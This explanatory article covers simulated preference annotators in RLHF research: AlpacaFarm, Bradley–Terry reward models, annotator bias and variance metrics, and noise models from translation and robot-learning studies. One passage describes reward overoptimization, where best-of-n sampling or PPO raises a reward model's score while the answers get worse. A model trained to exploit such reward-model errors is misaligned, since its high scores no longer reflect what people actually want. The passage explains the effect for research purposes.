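# Simulating human preference annotators for RLHF experiments

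## What does a simulated preference annotator stand in for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After this stage it writes fluently, but developers have little control over which of two fluent answers a user will get. In RLHF, people compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they choose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for this purpose, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its ideas to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

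Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who study RLHF methods often replace human annotators with a program, usually a suitably prompted LLM. This simulated preference annotator receives an instruction and two candidate answers and returns a label indicating which is better. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the practice early and fairly thoroughly by collecting both human and simulated labels and running RLHF experiments on each. The practice is now common enough that *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, ran a simulated experiment alongside its human one to check whether the substitution is sound.

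### From labels to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). This model writes two answers to each of several thousand instructions. An instruction and its two answers form a preference pair. A human or simulated annotator picks the better answer, and that choice is the label.

Training then needs judgments on far more answers than anyone could label by hand. A full run of the main training algorithm in AlpacaFarm generated about 200,000 answers. So a second model, the reward model, learns from the annotators' labels to score any answer, and its scores replace the annotators' judgments from then on.

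The link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. As Sun, Shen and Ton note, it has a long history of use in rating players and predicting wins in board games and sports. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

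Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the probability that an annotator prefers A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A researcher fits the reward model by making the annotators' labels as probable as possible under this formula. The scores therefore depend on how consistently annotators prefer one answer as well as on which answer they prefer, so two sets of annotators with the same favourites can produce rather different reward models. If annotators choose one sort of answer over another in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1. If they choose it in 95 out of 100, the gap is about 3. If they choose it every time, no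 finite gap fits best, and the gap keeps growing during fitting until something else limits it.

The last step is to find answers with high scores. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model as it is: the model writes n answers to an instruction, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, changes the model itself. It repeatedly generates answers and adjusts the model to raise this quantity on average:

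reward score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the SFT model)

The second term is a penalty that grows when the new model strongly favours answers the SFT model would rarely have written, and the constant β sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the SFT model's answers and may score very different ones inaccurately.

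Even with the penalty, the reward model remains an estimate, and it overrates some answers. Suppose one in every 500 answers is a bad one that the reward model scores above all the good ones. Best-of-4 sampling will draw such an answer on fewer than 1% of instructions, but best-of-1,024 sampling will draw at least one on about 87%. Because best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring answer, it will return a bad one each time this happens, so the average score rises while the answers get worse. Overoptimization is the point at which raising the score further makes answers worse by the annotators' own judgment. PPO can reach it too. In AlpacaFarm, a full run took 390 steps, but performance peaked after 40 to 80. To learn how far to optimize with a given method, a researcher needs an experiment in which this point comes at roughly the right place.

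### Why researchers replace the people

The obvious reason to simulate annotators is price. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 labels. Their substitute was an annotator pool, a set of simulated annotators from which the program draws one for each label. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 labels when they used it to evaluate finished models. A noisier version for labelling training data cost $6 per 1,000 because a random number generator produced half of its labels for free.

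The human training labels were a one-time cost of $3,000, which a well-funded laboratory might easily afford. The recurring cost of evaluation is probably the greater obstacle. Each new model needs its own evaluation, which costs $242 with human annotators, and someone tuning a method may want to try fifty versions. Evaluating all fifty would cost about $12,000 with human annotators and under $500 with the simulated pool.

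Simulation is also faster. AlpacaEval, an evaluation tool that grew out of the same work, estimates that a crowdworker takes a little over ten hours to produce 1,000 labels, while its recommended GPT-4 annotator takes about 24 minutes. The conference version of the AlpacaFarm paper estimates that a complete simulated experiment costs $70 and takes hours, compared with $3,150 and days for one using human feedback. The announcement by Stanford CRFM, the research centre to which several of the paper's authors belonged, gave higher figures of $200 and 24 hours for simulation.

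Simulated annotators also make experiments easier to repeat. A second laboratory cannot hire the same crowdworkers in the same frame of mind, so when its results differ from the first laboratory's, nobody can be sure whether the method or the crowdworkers caused the difference. With a simulated annotator, the second laboratory can rerun the same prompts as long as the provider keeps the underlying model available.

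### Good labels and humanlike labels

Researchers also use LLM labels for AI feedback, which looks almost identical to simulation but calls for different labels. In AI feedback, the developer wants a good model at the end and therefore wants the best labels available, whether they come from humans or LLMs. Dubois and colleagues give the example of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that replaces human judgments with an LLM's to make a model more helpful and less harmful. *Constitutional AI* adds no artificial noise to these judgments, and there would be no reason to. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also aims for better labels. Its LLM annotators worked from nearly the same guideline as its human ones and saw up to eight worked examples before each new pair, and its developers replaced weaker general-purpose models with stronger ones as these appeared.

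A simulation produces a finding about methods, such as that PPO beats best-of-n sampling or that a method stops helping after a certain amount of training. The finding has to hold when somebody repeats the work with people, so the simulated labels need to resemble the ones people would have given, including their mistakes and disagreements.

Suppose 70 out of 100 people would choose answer A in some preference pair. If the majority is right, the ideal annotator for AI feedback would presumably choose A every time, whereas the ideal annotator for simulation would choose A about 70% of the time. Dubois and colleagues define the simulation task this way, treating a human label as a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction and the two answers, and a simulated label as a draw from another distribution that should be close to the first. The simulated annotator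 therefore stands in for the whole spread of human labels on a pair, rather than for a particular person or the correct verdict.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) is a more recent experiment with the same aim. Its simulator takes scores from a reward model trained on real human feedback, turns each pair of scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws the label at random with that probability. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of winning is still labeled the loser 30% of the time. The reward model is also much larger than the models under study, which is meant to make the simulated choices complicated enough for results to carry over to people.

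Confusing the two aims can lead to opposite mistakes. One is to use an annotator built for consistency to simulate humans, which it may do poorly. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends evaluators whose labels hardly change from run to run, but adds that variability can be desirable when the purpose is to simulate humans. The other mistake is to train a model on simulated labels and release it. Stanford CRFM reported that models trained on labels from the right simulated annotator could do noticeably better with human judges, but called this transfer "brittle" and found that retraining on human labels still worked better.

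### How AlpacaFarm compared the two

Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaFarm as a "gym environment", the usual name in reinforcement learning for a software test bed. It plays a similar role to the simulators that robotics researchers routinely use to test a controller before they risk a machine on it. But a robot simulator rests on known physics, and nobody has an equation for what a crowdworker will prefer, so Dubois and colleagues had to check their simulator against people from end to end.

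They began with LLaMA 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This SFT model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both labelled these 10,000 pairs. Methods such as PPO that generate new answers during training could use a further 20,000 unlabelled instructions.

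The experiment then ran on two tracks. On the first, the authors trained models on simulated labels and had simulated annotators evaluate them. On the second, they trained models on human labels and had crowdworkers evaluate them. Both tracks measured the win rate, the share of instructions on which an annotator prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The 805 test instructions came from five public collections. The authors studied six methods in simulation and tested four of them on the human track. They left out the other two because these had done badly in development. This saved money, but nobody checked whether people would also have rated them poorly.

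Dubois and colleagues consider the simulator successful if it ranks the methods in the same order as people do, which it very nearly did in their data. They say explicitly that training a good model on simulated data is not the goal. This standard is looser than agreement on every label, because a simulator could get many individual pairs wrong and still rank the methods correctly if its errors hurt all of them about equally. It is also stricter in one respect, because a simulator could agree with the human majority on nearly every pair and still mislead researchers about how a method behaves under heavy optimization.

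The people on the human track were a small, selected group. The authors recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, and gave 34 candidates a qualifying test of 25 preference pairs. The five student authors had labelled these pairs and kept only those on which most of them agreed. Sixteen candidates matched the authors' answers more than 70% of the time and were hired at a median of $21 an hour. The authors later removed one worker whose labels agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Their discussion of limitations mentions 13 crowdworkers without explaining the lower number.

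Dropping a worker who seems to be guessing is normal practice, but the screening made the human labels more uniform than those of an unselected crowd would be. Using GPT-4 to spot the outlier may also have biased the labels slightly towards the simulator they were supposed to test, though the effect is probably small because only one worker out of sixteen was dropped. The human labels in the AlpacaFarm results come from roughly a dozen people who judge answers much as five Stanford students do.

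Even this group disagreed a good deal, partly because workers were told to weigh helpfulness, natural language and accuracy but ultimately to follow their own judgment and preference. In one test instruction, for example, a user wants help improving their handwriting. One worker might prefer a long list of exercises and another a few encouraging lines. Such differences between annotators' labels for the same pair are called inter-annotator variability. The first worker might also pick the encouraging lines on a different day, after a hundred other comparisons. When one annotator labels the same pair differently on different occasions, this is called intra-annotator variability.

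Differences between people and one person's inconsistency are hard to separate cleanly in the human data. Dubois and colleagues collected labels from four people for each of about 650 pairs, and when two of them disagree, their tastes may differ or one of them may have been careless. A simulation needs a separate mechanism for each. Dubois and colleagues imitated differences between people with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and a single person's inconsistency by reversing a quarter of the training labels at random. They added both because their first attempt, GPT-4 with a single prompt, varied much less than the crowdworkers did.

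## How are an annotator's bias and variance measured?

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 varied less than the crowdworkers. They compared the two using three related measures that apply equally to people and programs (agreement rate, variance and bias), which AlpacaEval's documentation defines exactly. All three rely on the 648 pairs of answers that were each labelled by four crowdworkers. Workers could mark an answer as better or only slightly better, and they chose the "slightly" options about 18% of the time. Dubois and colleagues merged the two grades for their experiments, so each label is a vote for one answer or the other.

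### Agreement and variance

The agreement rate is how often one label matches the majority of three human labels. To calculate it for people, AlpacaEval's code compares each of the four human labels on a pair with the majority of the other three, then averages the results over all pairs. The crowdworkers scored 65.7%. For a simulated annotator, the label being compared comes from the program instead of a person. AlpacaFarm's evaluation pool scored 65%, and one of its GPT-4 prompts scored 68%.

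Variance uses the same leave-one-out calculation, but all four labels come from one source and the code counts misses instead of matches. A program therefore has to label every pair four times. Only three splits are possible:

- **4–0.** Every label matches the other three, so the variance is 0.
- **3–1.** The lone dissenting label misses the majority of the other three. Each of the remaining labels still matches, because setting it aside leaves a 2–1 majority on its side. One miss in four gives 0.25.
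- **2–2.** Setting aside a vote for A leaves one A and two Bs, so it misses. The same happens to a vote for B. All four miss, which gives 1.

The variance estimate is correct on average, even though the value of 1 for a 2–2 split looks too high when a label on an evenly disputed pair should miss about half the time. Four random guesses split 4–0 one time in eight, 3–1 half the time and 2–2 three times in eight. These splits have values of 0, 0.25 and 1, which average to 0.5. An annotator who guesses therefore has a long-run variance of 0.5, and one who never changes its label has a variance of 0.

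The human variance is 34.3%, which is 100% minus the 65.7% agreement rate, because for people the two measures use the same calculation. Dubois and colleagues give the variance as 0.35 in most places and 0.34 in one. This difference doesn't matter because the sampling error with 648 pairs is about ±0.03.

This variance differs from the standard statistical variance, as AlpacaEval's documentation notes. The standard variance of a vote that goes to A with probability 0.73 is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, and for any probability it is at most 0.25.

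The four human labels on a pair come from four different people, whereas the four labels from a single prompted LLM come from one model and differ only because the code shuffles the order of the answers or the model samples its output at random. The human figure therefore includes differences between people, which the figure for a single LLM leaves out.

### What a variance of 0.35 implies about one label

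Suppose every pair has an answer that most people would prefer, and each label goes to that answer with probability q, independently of the other labels. Three labels produce a majority for the common answer if all three favour it, which has probability q³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The probability M of getting the common answer from a majority of three is the sum:

M = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

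A fourth label misses this majority in two ways. It can favour the common answer when the majority does not, or the reverse. So the variance is

V = q(1 − M) + (1 − q)M

If q = 0.73, then M = 0.821 and V = 0.73 × 0.179 + 0.27 × 0.821 ≈ 0.35. Under this model, crowdworkers who each pick the common answer about 73% of the time would produce the human variance in AlpacaFarm.

| Chance that one label favours the common answer (q) | Chance that a majority of three does (M) | Variance (V) |
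|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The variance falls slowly at first, so an annotator with q = 0.6 has a preference but almost the same variance as one who guesses.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard, which is surely false. With q = 0.73, it predicts that four crowdworkers will be unanimous on 29% of pairs, split 3–1 on 48% and split 2–2 on 23%. But the variance, V, would also be 0.35 in a crowd where everybody agreed on 30% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 70%. A reward model could learn something from every pair the first crowd labelled, but nothing from the pairs on which the second crowd tossed a coin.

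Repeated labels from LLMs suggest that difficulty can vary a lot between pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's majority verdict for that task. The medians for the two models were only 4% and 6%, but each model exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The sample was small, the comparisons were deliberately close, and the annotators were not people. Still, I would be surprised if human consistency varied much less across pairs, so q = 0.73 is best read as a summary of the crowd rather than a fact about any particular pair.

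### Why a perfect replica would not score zero on bias

Bias is how often a simulated annotator's majority label for a pair differs from the human majority label. The simulated annotator labels each pair four times, and each pair also has four human labels. If either set splits 2–2, the code picks one of the two answers at random.

AlpacaEval defines human bias as zero because it compares the human majority with itself. The comparison is harder for a simulated annotator because its four labels are a fresh sample. The fair human baseline would be a second panel of four equally good crowdworkers labelling the same pairs.

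The formula for M estimates how well that panel would do. A majority of four with ties broken at random has the same chance of finding the common answer as a majority of three, so with q = 0.73 each panel finds it on 82.1% of pairs. The probability that exactly one panel finds it, and the two therefore differ, is 2 × 0.821 × 0.179, or 0.29. This probability is higher if pairs vary in difficulty, reaching 0.35 for the crowd that agrees on 30% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. These figures are calculated from the published variance, and Dubois and colleagues do not report them.

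A perfect replica of the crowd would therefore score between 0.29 and 0.35. Dubois and colleagues report a bias of 0.33 for one of their best GPT-4 annotators and 0.38 for the evaluation pool, and AlpacaEval's recommended GPT-4 annotator scores 0.28. These scores are near the replica's range, so they leave rather little error to explain. They would suggest that simulated annotators get about a third of all pairs wrong only if a perfect replica scored zero. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that its bias figure is "likely an overestimate" of what unlimited labels would show, but does not say by how much.

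The measure also favours consistent annotators. Write M_h for the chance that the human majority finds the common answer and M_s for the same chance in the simulator. If the two share the same common answer on every pair, the expected bias is

M_h(1 − M_s) + M_s(1 − M_h)

An annotator that always picks the common answer has M_s = 1 and scores 0.18. The replica, which resembles people much more closely, scores 0.29.

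This makes it risky to compare the biases of annotators with different variances. AlpacaEval includes an annotator that always prefers the longer answer, and its bias is 0.38, the same as that of AlpacaFarm's evaluation pool. But the pool has a variance of 0.26, so its bias would be about 0.24 even if it shared all of the crowd's common answers, while the length rule's bias could in principle have been 0.18. The pool's bias is therefore 0.14 above the lowest it could have been, and the length rule's is 0.20 above.

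Collecting more labels per pair would mostly fix the problem. With 21 labels on each side instead of four, a replica with q = 0.73 would score about 0.02. Yagubyan found that an LLM needed 11 repeats on average before its majority matched its 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, and the same calculation gives 11 labels for a human pair with q = 0.73. It would be cheaper to measure the baseline directly with a second panel of four, which would cost about $780 at AlpacaFarm's rates. More labels would not help on pairs where people are evenly divided, because those pairs have no common answer.

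### How much people disagree depends on the task

The variance of 0.35 is specific to one group of people and one set of pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports far more agreement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Its 58 human annotators, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another on 81% of first-turn comparisons and 82% of second-turn ones.

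The 81% is the chance that two random people agree, while AlpacaFarm's 66% is the chance that one person matches a majority, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Two AlpacaFarm crowdworkers would agree on 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²) if all pairs were equally hard, and on up to 65% if difficulty varies. The real gap is therefore wider than the 15 points between 81% and 66%.

Part of the gap comes from ties. MT-Bench annotators could call a comparison a tie, and the 81% excludes those comparisons. Including them lowers first-turn agreement to 63%, but that figure counts it as a disagreement when one annotator calls a tie and the other picks a winner. AlpacaFarm forced a choice on every pair. Excluding ties reduces the number of MT-Bench comparisons from 721 to 479, so about a third involved one. If annotators had been forced to choose on these and had chosen at random, overall agreement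 would have been about 71%. On that rough estimate, ties account for about half of the gap.

The annotators and the answers they compared probably account for much of the rest. MT-Bench compared six models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and answers that differ greatly in quality are easy to compare. GPT-4's agreement with the human annotators rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones, and agreement between humans presumably rises similarly.

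Agreement of 81% corresponds to q = 0.89 and a variance of about 0.13, or up to 0.19 if difficulty varies. A simulated annotator tuned to AlpacaFarm's variance of 0.35 would be far too noisy for comparisons with 81% agreement, but it could be too consistent for AlpacaFarm's own training pairs. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the pairs behind the 0.35 compare some model's answer with a reference model's. The training pairs contain two answers from the same SFT model, which are likely to be closer in quality, so people's preferences may well vary more on them than 0.35 implies.

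Published noise rates need similar care. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy labels in preference data at 20 to 40%, defining a noisy label as one that disagrees with a ground truth such as an expert's preference. The only rate it collects for human annotators, 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, is 100% minus the agreement rates of 81% and 63%, so it measures how often two people disagree with each other rather than how often an annotator disagrees with the ground truth.

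Treating the rate at which two experts disagree as each expert's error rate makes a simulation too noisy. If two experts disagree on 19% of pairs, each departs from the common answer on only about 11%. Flipping 19% of the correct labels for each expert would produce simulated experts who disagree with each other on 31% of pairs.

The other noise rates in the collection are for programs, and they also vary by task. Gao and colleagues list reward-model noise rates of 21 to 27% on summaries of Reddit posts and 35 to 37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

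### Chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of options, because guessing produces more agreement when there are fewer of them. Kappa statistics correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each uses each label. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators and calculates chance agreement from the label frequencies of the whole group.

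*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports raw agreement of 66% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 among three experts on a subset of MT-Bench. The experts had three options, counting ties, and chance agreement was about 33%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49. The same correction gives only 0.32 for AlpacaFarm's 66% agreement, where chance is 50%.

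When there are two answers and their order is random, chance agreement is always close to 50%. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

Kappa also cannot distinguish bias from variance. An ideal simulator that perfectly replicates a crowd with q = 0.73 agrees with a random crowdworker on 61% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.21. An annotator that never varies and picks the less popular answer on 27% of pairs has the same agreement rate and the same kappa.

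### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues object that researchers usually report agreement without a rule for how much is enough, and their test supplies one. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

For each example, the test calculates the share of the remaining people who chose the LLM's label and the share who chose the excluded person's label. It then calculates how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the LLM's. The LLM wins against that person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the cost and effort the LLM saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The LLM passes if, after a correction for multiple tests,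 it wins against at least half of the people.

The test is hard to pass. When Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with a plain prompt on the MT-Bench subset, none passed, even with the larger allowance for experts.

This procedure seems sensible for choosing a substitute annotator, but it rewards the wrong behaviour for simulation. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible annotator under their test always predicts the majority vote. Such an annotator does at least as well as the excluded person on every example. A perfect replica of three crowdworkers with q = 0.73 would do so on only about 88% of examples, because it sometimes sides with the minority, as people do. By a rough calculation, with 100 examples and an ε of 0.1, the replica would score close to the pass mark and fail in many samples.

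Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. For subjective tasks, they call for other methods that treat disagreement as a feature and assess whether an LLM can represent a range of opinions.

Ordinary agreement rates can go some way towards this if one combines three of them. Let HH be how often two people agree, SS how often two labels from the simulator agree, and HS how often a person and the simulator agree. If people choose answer A with probability a and the simulator chooses it with probability b, a little algebra gives

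HH + SS − 2HS = 2(a − b)²

Averaged over pairs, this quantity is zero only when the simulator's probability matches the human one on every pair. Unlike the bias measure, it is zero for a perfect replica even with few labels per pair, apart from sampling error. An annotator that always picks the answer 73% of people prefer scores 0.61 + 1 − 1.46 = 0.15, which corresponds to a gap of 0.27 between the two probabilities. Dubois and colleagues chart all three kinds of agreement for their annotators but do not combine them this way.

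Because the quantity cannot be negative, an annotator can agree with people more often than they agree with one another only if its own repeated labels agree even more often. GPT-4 matched the MT-Bench experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, and the experts matched one another on 81%. If both rates came from the same comparisons, which is only roughly true, two independent GPT-4 labels would have to agree at least 89% of the time.

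## How can a formula imitate the errors of human raters?

One way to simulate noisy human labels, older than prompting an LLM, is to use a formula. The researcher picks a task that already has a numerical score for every possible answer, treats this score as the truth, and distorts it in ways meant to resemble human error. The learning algorithm receives only the distorted score, so the researcher can later use the true score to check whether the model improved.

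### Rounding, noise and skew

Machine translation has a suitable score in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation by a person. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used it to simulate people who rate translations. Their model translates a sentence, receives one rating for that translation, and adjusts itself to earn higher ratings. Earlier experiments of this kind had given the model the exact BLEU score. Nguyen and colleagues objected that people use coarse scales, disagree about the same translation, and can be harsh or generous across the board. They wrote one function for each of these habits. In all three, s is the true score between 0 and 1, and s′ is the simulated rating:

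Rounding: s′ = round(g × s) / g

Noise: s′ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λ × σ(s)²

Skew: s′ = s^ρ

The parameter g sets how fine the scale is. With g = 5 there are six possible ratings in steps of 0.2, and with g = 1 the only ratings are 0 and 1. A ρ above 1 lowers scores, as a harsh annotator would, and a ρ below 1 raises them, as a generous one would. Variance has its standard statistical meaning here, unlike the annotator variance of 0.35 in AlpacaFarm.

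Only the noise function comes from human data. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had rated 7,200 translated sentences, with several ratings for each. Nguyen and colleagues treated the average rating of each sentence as its true score and fitted two straight lines to the spread of individual ratings around it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is

σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise

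People therefore agree about very bad and very good translations and differ most about middling ones, where the standard deviation exceeds 30 points.

A translation with a true score of 0.38 is about average for the German-to-English model before it learned from ratings. Rounding that score with g = 5 gives round(1.9) / 5 = 0.4, and rounding with g = 1 gives 0. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.64 × 38 − 0.02 = 24.3 points, or 0.243, so with λ = 1 about two thirds of the noisy ratings fall between 0.14 and 0.62. Because a normal distribution has no lower limit, around 6% fall below zero, which no human rating could do. A harsh annotator with ρ = 2 gives the translation 0.14, and a generous one with ρ = 0.5 gives it 0.62.

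Nguyen and colleagues tested the functions on TED talks in German and Chinese. With exact scores, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised average BLEU by 2.82 points out of 100 for German and 1.08 for Chinese. Rounding did no harm as long as g was at least 5. Noise at the human level (λ = 1) cut the gain by about 30% in both languages, but noise with 20% of the human variance did no harm. Skew left at least 90% of the gain intact at most settings. It did serious damage only at ρ = 4, where the gain for Chinese fell by 35%.

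Noise probably does more damage than skew because it can change which translation looks better. If the translation that scores 0.38 is compared with one that scores 0.50, skew changes both scores but always keeps the second ahead, while human-level noise gives the worse translation the higher rating about 39% of the time. Harshness also partly cancels out because this algorithm learns from the difference between each rating and a prediction of it, and the predictions fall when the ratings do. Extreme skew is still harmful because it squeezes low scores together. With ρ = 4, scores of 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.008 and 0.026, which leaves very little difference to learn from.

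Averaging independent ratings from five annotators per translation cuts the variance to 20% of a single rating's, which should bring human noise down to the harmless level. This may still be a poor use of money, since single ratings preserved 70% of the gain and the other four annotators could rate new translations instead.

The 30% figure is less certain, because it assumes that people disagree about a translation with a BLEU score of 38 as much as they do about one with an average human rating of 38. BLEU penalises a good translation for using different words from the reference. If people would rate such a translation at 90, where the fitted standard deviation is only about 7 points, the simulation would add far too much noise.

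The damage also depends on what the algorithm has to learn. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh, 2020) applied the same kinds of distortion to an easier problem, choosing which of eight finished translation systems to use. Noise with λ = 1 did not lower the BLEU score of any of the three algorithms tested, presumably because it averages out when there are only eight systems to compare. Skew did the most harm overall, lowering one algorithm's score from 48.9 to 45.2, though another's rose slightly. The paper describes its skew setting of 0.25 as a harsher critic, but in the original formula a ρ of 0.25 makes the annotator more generous.

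### From simulated ratings to real ones

Simulated ratings had already misled researchers at least once. In an experiment on translating an online shop's product titles, 148,000 five-star ratings from users failed to improve a translation model, although simulated ratings had worked in the same domain. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the failure to unreliable users and tried again with more careful annotators. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in pairs.

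Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the human ratings and another on BLEU scores for the same 800 translations. They used each to train the same translation model, which started at 27.0 BLEU. It reached 28.2 with simulated ratings and 28.1 with human ones. When the reward models learned from pairwise comparisons instead, it reached 27.8 in both cases. The simulation therefore predicted both the size of the improvement and the advantage of ratings over comparisons.

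This is a good result for simulation, but the test was fairly easy. Kreutzer and colleagues corrected each student's ratings for personal harshness and then averaged them across students, which removes much of the skew and noise that the 2017 functions add. Their simulated ratings had no added noise. The experiment shows that clean scores can predict what happens with carefully cleaned human ratings, but it doesn't show whether the fitted noise would predict what happens with raw ones. Both reward models were also trained on 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which made up about four fifths of their training batches, so it is less surprising that they gave similar results.

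### Errors in preference labels

RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which need different formulas. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) supplies a set of them for reinforcement learning with simulated robots. The simulated annotator, called a teacher, compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. The task's reward function assigns a number to every step, and a clip's true score is the sum of these numbers. In earlier simulations, the annotator always preferred the clip with the higher score. *B-Pref* modifies this perfect annotator in five ways.

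The most important change makes the choice random:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × s(A)) / [exp(β × s(A)) + exp(β × s(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality constant, β, and researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. When β = 0, the annotator chooses either clip with equal probability. As β grows, the annotator becomes more likely to choose the clip with the higher score.

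The second change is myopia, which gives later steps more weight because people may remember the end of a clip best. The formula multiplies the reward at each step by γ once for every step that remains in the clip. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. The annotator can also skip a pair if neither clip reaches a minimum score, or declare a tie if the scores differ by less than a threshold. Finally, it can reverse the chosen label by mistake with probability ε. AlpacaFarm flips labels at random in the same way, with ε = 0.25.

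β and ε both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. Suppose the true scores in three pairs of clips differ by 0.2, 1 and 3. One annotator follows the choice rule with β = 1. The other always identifies the better clip but reverses its label with probability 0.25.

| Gap between true scores | Wrong labels with β = 1 | Wrong labels with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
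| 3 | 5% | 25% |
| Average | 26% | 25% |

The two annotators have about the same error rate overall. The β annotator makes most of its errors on the closest pair, where choosing the worse clip matters least, while the ε annotator is as likely to get an obvious choice wrong as a close one.

A reward model would also learn different things from the two annotators. With enough labels from the first, it recovers the gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3. With the second, random flipping makes the better clip win 75% of the time in every pair, so the best-fitting gap is always 1.1 and the model learns which clip is better but not by how much.

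The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because the formula uses only β multiplied by the gap between them. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Reward scales differ between the tasks in B-Pref, so Lee and colleagues tied their thresholds for skips and ties to the robot's current average performance, but they kept β at 1 throughout. The same setting could therefore produce a nearly perfect annotator in one task and a very noisy one in another.

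### Which errors do the most harm?

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward model from preferences, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking and two manipulation tasks. They added one fault at a time to the perfect annotator. Both algorithms often did badly when labels could be wrong, either from the choice rule with β = 1 or random mistakes with ε = 0.1. Replacing each all-or-nothing label with a 95% to 5% split, a common remedy, barely helped PEBBLE against random mistakes.

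Ties and skips did much less harm, and on the four-legged walking task they could even produce better results than perfect labels. This makes sense for ties, because a perfect annotator gives the same label whether two clips are almost equal or one is far better, whereas a tie trains the reward model to give the two clips similar scores.

The original results are mostly in charts, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give numbers for PEBBLE with several of the same annotators:

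| Simulated annotator | Two-legged walking (average return) | Button pressing (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 100% |
| Declares ties | 931 | 100% |
| Skips pairs | 904 | 100% |
| Myopic, γ = 0.9 | 763 | 99.8% |
| Random mistakes, ε = 0.1 | 749 | 93% |
| Random mistakes, ε = 0.3 | 431 | 22% |

Performance varied a lot between runs, so the small difference between myopia and 10% mistakes on the walking task is not meaningful. The collapse at 30% mistakes is much too large to be chance, and it happened even though Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels at that error rate. They did not include the choice rule with β = 1 in this comparison.

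These numbers concern robot controllers, some of which learned from only 500 to 1,000 labels, so they are weak evidence about how much noise a language model can tolerate. They are more informative about which errors do the most harm. Confidently choosing the wrong clip does a great deal more harm than reporting that two clips can't be told apart, which does little. A simulation that forces a choice on every pair, as AlpacaFarm does, removes the option to report that the two can't be told apart.

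### Taking the scores from a language model

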